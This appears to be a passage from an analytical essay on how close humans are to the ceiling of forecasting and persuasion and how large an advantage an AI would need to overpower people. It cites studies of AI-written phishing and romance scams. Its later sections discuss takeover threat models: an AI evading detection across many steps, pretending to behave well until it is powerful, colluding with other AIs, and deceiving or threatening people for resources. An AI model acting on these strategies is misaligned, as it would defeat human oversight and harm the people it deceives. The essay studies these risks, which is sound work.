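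The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half the questions come from data such as share prices, and in early results 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Cassi's system was the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on those. It did so by splitting each question into smaller ones, searching the news and combining several models' forecasts.

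But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the ones the newest AI systems answered. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company also points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and says no leading AI laboratory has accepted its invitation to a direct contest.

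### Copied prices and short questions

An AI could also match human forecasters by copying them. For each market question, ForecastBench gave both people and AI systems a recent market price, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters add to the information in the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to do better, and with so many entries, two could look that good by chance. Simple AI models that didn't see the price did hardly better than answering 50% every time. The same models did much better when they saw the price, but still worse than if they had just repeated it.

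Copying market prices could explain why AI now forecasts about as well as people, and it would also make AI likely to plateau at about that level, since the prices come largely from human bettors. But copying can't be the whole explanation. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although the bots could still look up market prices elsewhere. Agreeing with the price also wouldn't make a bettor rich, yet one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. Speed probably explains part of this, because an AI can check hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. The return is also one of the best in Kalshi's history, and developers who lost their money are less likely to make the news.

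Good Judgment describes a test by the Financial Times in which an AI only matched the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions. The AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters were certain of the cut that followed, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. One decision is weak evidence, but Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these questions.

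Nearly all the evidence comes from short, clear forecasting questions. For example, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters avoid ambiguity by asking narrow questions, which can leave out what matters most.

Governments and companies often want conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did much worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts think it is still behind the best people. Forecasts over many years are even harder to judge, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

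### Why a tie fits both views

The ties between AI and people in 2026 don't show how close people are to the ceiling, because AI had to draw level with them before it could overtake them. The bots gained only one point between the spring and the summer. This could be the start of a plateau, but the margin of error is large enough that the real gain could have been several points.

*Telling the Future* gives one reason to expect better forecasts from AI. AI forecasters sometimes can't open web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning. The first problem should be easy to fix, so these systems can probably still improve. We can't tell from this how much they would improve, and people are overconfident too.

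The main evidence for a low ceiling is the study of sport and films that Reeves helped to write. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, used over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the takings of about 100 films to compare markets with opinion polls and very simple models. Their crudest football model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won that often in the past. A slightly better one used each team's last 16 games:

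chance of a home win = 0.58 + (R₁ − R₂)/2,

where R₁ is the share of those games that the home team won and R₂ is the visitors' share. If the home team had won 10 and the visitors 6, the model would give the home team a 70.5% chance.

The crudest model had a Brier score of about 0.24, the better one 0.22, and the betting markets 0.21. Gamblers could use anything known about the teams, and in 2008 they bet more than $1.1 billion on football in Nevada alone, yet their forecasts were only slightly better than those of a one-line formula.

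We can't tell from the scores whether the markets made avoidable mistakes or were as accurate as anyone could be. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score 0.21 on average if every favourite had a 70% chance.

Alexander thinks the markets' gain was larger than it looks. The crudest model's forecasts of the winning margin were typically wrong by 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records reduced this error to 13.7, and the markets' additional information reduced it to 13.3. So the additional information helped half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Goel and his colleagues checked whether the markets' advantage was small because leagues keep teams evenly matched. They looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, and the markets' advantage over the simple model was still only about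 half a point.

Reeves still expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. But in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* he denies that this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's general view. He thinks AI will far surpass people at most things and that forecasting is an exception, because so much of what people want to predict is chaotic. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, where an AI's inability to beat a child wouldn't show that the AI is weak.

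Even if AI forecasting plateaued permanently at the human level because events were unpredictable, that would not imply a similar limit on designing drugs or finding faults in software.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

In August 2026 Alexander tried to estimate how good a forecaster could possibly be. On Astral Codex Ten he used a scale on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then assumed that the best possible AI would surpass the best people by as much as some earlier advance had surpassed what came before it. Three choices of earlier advance give three estimates:

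| Earlier advance | Estimated ceiling | AI's average forecast, if the market says 50% and the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of exceptional ones | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess to the best possible chess | 85 | 62% |

An improvement from 50% to 54% sounds tiny, but it would take considerable skill. Suppose the market gives 50% to a large group of events, half of which really have a 64% chance and half a 36% chance, and the AI can tell which are which. Of the events that happen, 64% will be ones to which the AI gave 64%, and the rest will be ones to which it gave 36%. Its average forecast for them is

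0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% = 54%.

To average 62%, the AI would have to distinguish events with about a 75% chance from events with about a 25% chance when the market priced them the same, and anyone who could do that would make a lot of money trading.

In Metaculus's head-to-head scoring, the estimates would put the AI between about 4 and 13 points ahead of the market on these questions. Even the highest estimate is smaller than the professionals' 20-point lead over the bots in spring 2025. If the estimates are roughly right, there is more room for improvement above the best human forecasters than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, but no more than the gap the bots closed in a single year.

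Alexander admits that nearly every step in the estimates is a guess. He worked out some of the reference points roughly, with help from AI. The second estimate depends on Samotsvety's score of 50, which comes from the team's own account of its record. A reviewer told Alexander that 40 might be more realistic in ordinary conditions. At 40, the team's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the second estimate falls from 65 to 45.

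The chess estimate is even weaker. Alexander rounds the 2.4-pawn handicap up to three pawns, treats this as three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Adding the result to Samotsvety's score gives 95 if the team's score is 50, and 55 if it is 40. More importantly, nobody has shown that a pawn in chess corresponds to any particular amount of forecasting skill.

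Alexander's figures suggest that people would learn whether AI goes beyond the human level well before they learned which estimate of the ceiling was closest. In July he put the best AI forecasters at about 31 and their progress at about 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would pass the professionals by early 2027 but would not reach 56 until late 2028. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected a slightly later date, mid-2027, for ordinary AI models to pass its professionals without the extra programs that forecasting companies build around them.

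### Mistakes that forecasters could have avoided

One way to look for room for improvement is to find cases where somebody did better with the same information. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found one in 2015. According to Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen and which wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters must have been making many avoidable mistakes.

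Superforecasters seem to have made avoidable mistakes about AI. They have underestimated its progress year after year, and so have AI systems that forecast in the same way. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that in the summer of 2026 superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. He counts that forecast among their failures. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and their repeated underestimates may all come from one mistake. But Alexander notes that AI specialists have predicted AI's progress better, so the information needed for better forecasts was available.

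The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test that could measure the ceiling more directly. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point and count how often an event follows. The institute wants to study whether AI understands causes, but these counts also give an estimate of the event's true probability, p, which nobody can observe in the real world. Researchers could then calculate the irreducible error, p(1 − p), and see how much of each forecaster's error was avoidable. A game is much simpler than world politics, so the result wouldn't show how predictable elections are.

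As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up. No AI has clearly beaten a team of trained people, and the prediction covers teams with simple tools. In oliviahelens' view, the forecasting and persuasion predictions were already false or soon would be, but that was premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim, that people are close to the limit, is still open. If an AI kept a steady lead of 10 points over Metaculus's professionals, that would be good evidence against the claim. A lead of 2 or 3 points would be arguable, because they never said how large a lead would be meaningful.

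### How persuasive AI is compared with people

Experiments on persuasion usually measure how far someone's opinion moves, or how many people do what the persuader wants. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online for about ten minutes with another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random, and asked people before and after the debate how much they agreed with a statement. GPT-4 did about as well as a person when it had no information about its opponent. When it was given basic facts such as the opponent's age, education and politics, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81% higher than a human debater's, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Human debaters did not clearly benefit from the same facts.

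GPT-4 competed against ordinary participants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people. In a separate experiment with 4,955 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages written by GPT-4 with messages by human experts in persuasion. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive overall and more persuasive on some issues. This is another tie with the best people, although GPT-4 is now an old model and a single message gives an AI no chance to respond to objections.

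*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on what makes an AI more persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased the average change in opinion by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, raising a 10-point effect to 20 points would take nearly two million times as much computing power.

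Those steeply diminishing returns apply only to making models larger. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The researchers' most persuasive system moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

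The most effective approach was to present many factual claims, which suggests that the models' strength was quick access to relevant material more than special insight into the listener. The more persuasive systems were also less accurate, and about 30% of the most persuasive one's claims were wrong. These experiments had no human persuaders for comparison, so they can't show whether the models were more persuasive than a skilled person could be.

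An earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-turn political persuasion* (2025), found the same pattern for written messages. It compared 24 models, and the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject. Once a model can do both reliably, making it larger may add little. This is some evidence for a low ceiling on what one short message can achieve, but a long conversation gives a persuader many more opportunities.

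### Persuading people to act against their interests

A person loses nothing directly by changing their opinion about a tax. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's condition in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers in a quiz, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study had 1,242 participants.

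| Persuader's aim | People who followed the AI | People who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| A wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Quiz takers who followed the wrong advice lost money, so they acted against their own interests. The AI's advantage over the human persuaders was also larger when it was misleading people. But the sums were small, the human persuaders were again untrained, and the quiz takers thought they were choosing the answer that would pay.

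Being deceived about one's interests is different from knowingly giving them up. Most fraud depends on deception. In one of two experiments that imitate such fraud, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails urging them to click a link, as criminals do to steal passwords. About 12% clicked the link in a generic message. Emails from an AI that had researched each person online got 54% to click, the same share as emails from human experts.

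The second experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gressel and colleagues, imitated a romance scam. For a week, 22 people messaged two partners, one human and one AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) agreed to the AI's request, and 18% (roughly four) agreed to the human's. This is the most direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. However, a difference of about six people could easily be partly luck, and professional fraudsters might have done better than the human partners.

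A much larger 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested an AI model on about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, money and health. The model could change what participants believed and did when the researchers told it to manipulate them. This confirms that the danger is real, but the study did not compare the model with trained human manipulators.

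The prediction about persuasion is therefore more doubtful than the one about forecasting, though there is less evidence against it. AI has beaten untrained people at misleading others and has matched experts at writing deceptive emails. Reeves, who accepts persuasion as a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, was still not convinced in July 2026 that AI had become superhuman at it. A decisive experiment would compare the best current models with experienced salespeople or fraud investigators, in long conversations with large sums of money at stake. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment in which people could lose their savings, so better evidence may have to come from police and bank records of what criminals achieve with and without AI.

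## How large an advantage would have to be to be dangerous

An AI no more persuasive than a good fraudster could still cheat far more people, because it could talk to millions at once. The danger from an AI therefore depends on more than how far it surpasses people at any one task.

An advantage is decisive if it would let an AI get its way against everyone who tried to stop it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

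Whether an AI's advantage is decisive depends on its opponents as well as on how far humans fall short of the best possible performance. An AI could be far from all-powerful and still overpower people, just as humans can't predict the weather a month ahead but still decide whether gorillas survive. An AI could also be better than people at most tasks and still be easy to contain. The best chess programs play far better than any human, but anyone can switch them off.

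### How a small edge adds up

Suppose an AI competes with people in 101 contests of equal importance, such as bids for contracts, and whoever wins more of them comes out ahead. If the AI has a 55% chance in each contest and the results are independent, its chance of winning at least 51 is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 84%,

where k runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k contests the AI wins. The same calculation for other cases gives:

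| AI's chance in each contest | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

The edge adds up because luck evens out over many contests. The AI's chance stays at 55% if a single contest decides everything, or if one shared cause, such as a change in the law, settles all 101 contests the same way. Opponents may also copy the AI's methods. If they match it after 20 contests, its chance of winning the majority falls from 84% to about 58%.

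Repetition works against an AI that must succeed every time. If a secret plan had 101 steps and the AI had a 99% chance of escaping notice at each, it would have only a 36% chance of completing the plan unnoticed (0.99¹⁰¹). But if the AI could keep trying and people had to stop every attempt, repetition would help it. If people had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 101 attempts.

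In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen gives more examples of small advantages that bring large rewards. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of 3% would make two thirds more profit if better planning saved it 2% of its revenue. An investor who earned 6% a year instead of 5% would have about 60% more money after 50 years. Advantages can also multiply. If a scientist's output depends on motivation times intelligence times creativity, someone who is 20% better at each will produce 73% more.

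Grace doubts that intelligence turns into power so readily. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. The earnings estimate is good evidence that a small edge in intelligence brings a modest gain when money, allies and position also count. The elephant comparison is weaker evidence because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything.

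### Many copies of an ordinary mind

An AI with enough copies might not need to be better than people at anything to be dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in reply to Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos. He expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people could do, working together at 100 times human speed and controlling trillions of robot bodies. That AI would do as much thinking as 10¹⁵ people, about 125,000 times the number alive today, even though each of its minds would be no better than a clever person's and all of them together still couldn't predict a chaotic system for long.

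At the brain's efficiency, this would take 20,000 terawatts, roughly 1,000 times the power humanity uses now. Byrnes's example is therefore about what is possible in principle and doesn't describe anything people could build soon.

Karnofsky makes the argument with smaller numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just trained an AI as capable as a person could use the same computers to run many copies. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies for a year, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Forethought's figures, 10²⁹ operations for training and 10¹⁵ operations per second to match one brain, give only about 3 million copies for a year. In either case, the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

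In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it tried, and that the key question is whether it would choose to. Fifty million people thinking at ten times normal speed would do as much thinking as 500 million people, or about 6% of humanity. The country's advantage would therefore have to come from its talent, its speed, and its working towards one purpose while the rest of the world was divided.

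Having many minds helps less when a task is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a superintelligence made of many smaller minds as especially good at work they can do in parallel. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A million copies of an ordinary physicist might never have discovered general relativity, and bottlenecks such as slow experiments would hold up all of them. But looking for faults in thousands of computer systems is easy to divide, and so is deceiving thousands of people.

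### What the conquistadors had

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of people have often dominated others through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, sets out the example in detail. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spaniards eventually took the whole empire. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and to greater skill in strategy and diplomacy,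 which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. He concludes that a small AI might take over the world in favourable circumstances without godlike technology.

However, Cortés had far more than 500 men when he won. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without local allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs first fought the Spaniards, then chose to join them. When the people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out in 1520, he retreated to Tlaxcaltec territory and prepared his second attack there.

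Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after Cortés had fled, and within months it killed the new emperor, Cuitlahuac. Kokotajlo thinks the disease had fairly little to do with the city's fall, because it killed Cortés's allies too and a large army still defended the city. But losing a ruler in the middle of a war could do great damage even if both sides lost the same number of soldiers. The Incas too had suffered an epidemic, as well as a civil war, by the time they met Pizarro.

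Historians disagree about the role of technology. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, considers it central if it includes ships, horses, steel and printing presses as well as guns. Following the biologist Jared Diamond, she traces the technological gap to the crops that grew wild in each region, which let people in Eurasia take up full-time farming much earlier. She emphasises that this implies no difference in intelligence. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, part of a university textbook, instead describes a political defeat, caused by the deaths of two rulers and the choices of the Aztecs' allies and enemies.

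Neither explanation fits the claim that a small advantage was enough. If Townsend is right, the Spaniards had a head start of thousands of years. If the textbook is right, most of the force that destroyed the empire came from Mexico. The two sides were also equally intelligent, so the conquest can't show how much an advantage in intelligence is worth.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how a newcomer with few resources can win by joining an existing conflict. Carballo explains that a dominant city in Mexico usually taxed the cities it defeated and left them to govern themselves. The Tlaxcaltecs, who helped the Spaniards, therefore expected a different result from the one they got, although they kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. A government that gave an AI control of its weapons to defeat a rival could misjudge its ally in a similar way.

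The best evidence that a modest advantage can be dangerous is Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, his enemies sometimes had more cannon, and no epidemic helped him. But Kokotajlo is wrong that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, because that year he attacked Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

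Many such expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo also denies that he picked out a few successes. One of the worst failures was led by Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés. Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. He had the same kind of weapons and horses as Cortés but no comparable local allies.

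### People would have AI on their side too

The Aztecs had no steel or horses of their own, but people in a conflict with an AI would probably have other AI systems to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that access to AI often favours defenders. A software company can use AI to search its own programs for faults and repair them before an attacker finds them, and Google already does this for open-source software.

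Narayanan and Kapoor would also give each AI only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and trust it with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This protection could fail if an AI behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine an AI system's internals as well as its behaviour. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although weapons could well decide a conflict.

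Karnofsky replies more directly to the idea that one group of AIs would keep another in check. If the AIs were willing to work together against people, every system that people had deployed for their own defence would be on the other side. Copies of the same model might do this, since they would probably share any hidden goal learned in training. It is less clear why models from rival companies would cooperate. Kokotajlo thinks they might win even while competing with each other, as the conquistadors did. But Cortés could absorb Narváez's defeated soldiers into his army because they also wanted gold and land, and AIs with different goals might have less to offer one another.

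An AI might also lack the money, allies, legal rights and trust that Grace counts among the sources of power, and it would have to get electricity, computers and factories from the people who already own them. She compares AIs to corporations, which have their own goals and abilities far beyond any individual's, yet remain more or less under human control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a corporation acts through employees who can refuse to do something terrible, and a company staffed by copies of one AI would not have that safeguard.

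Karnofsky expects that AIs could get what they needed by paying, deceiving or threatening people, who might rent computers or buy property for them. Amodei considers an AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to his own view, but he replies that AIs could take control of existing robots and cars, and that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. Recruiting people is risky for an AI, though, because any of them might go to the police. As with the 101 secret steps, a plan that needs many people is likely to be exposed even if each person has only a small chance of exposing it.

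### When numbers matter more than skill

Grace thinks the outcome depends partly on how much thinking AIs do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. The outcome also depends on how much of this thinking would serve the AIs' own goals, since most of it might go into the work people had given them.

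A takeover would be easier if AIs were cheap to run, if most of them were copies of the same model, and if companies and armies had already connected them to factories and weapons. People would be much safer if AIs reliably reported one another's misbehaviour, or if the number of AIs grew slowly enough for people to learn from early failures. A warning would help only if people could still shut the systems down, which would be hard once hospitals and power stations depended on them.

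If greater numbers and speed are enough to make AI dangerous, it matters much less how close people are to the best possible performance. Suppose the best humans already forecast, planned and persuaded as well as any single mind could. At 100 watts a copy, the 114 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency projects for data centres in 2030 could run about a billion AIs of equal skill. A smaller number of copies, each running 100 times faster than a person, could do a year's planning in less than four days. Room for improvement beyond the best humans would matter most where a single exceptional idea could achieve what any number of ordinary ones could not, such as an idea for a weapon that nobody had a defence against.
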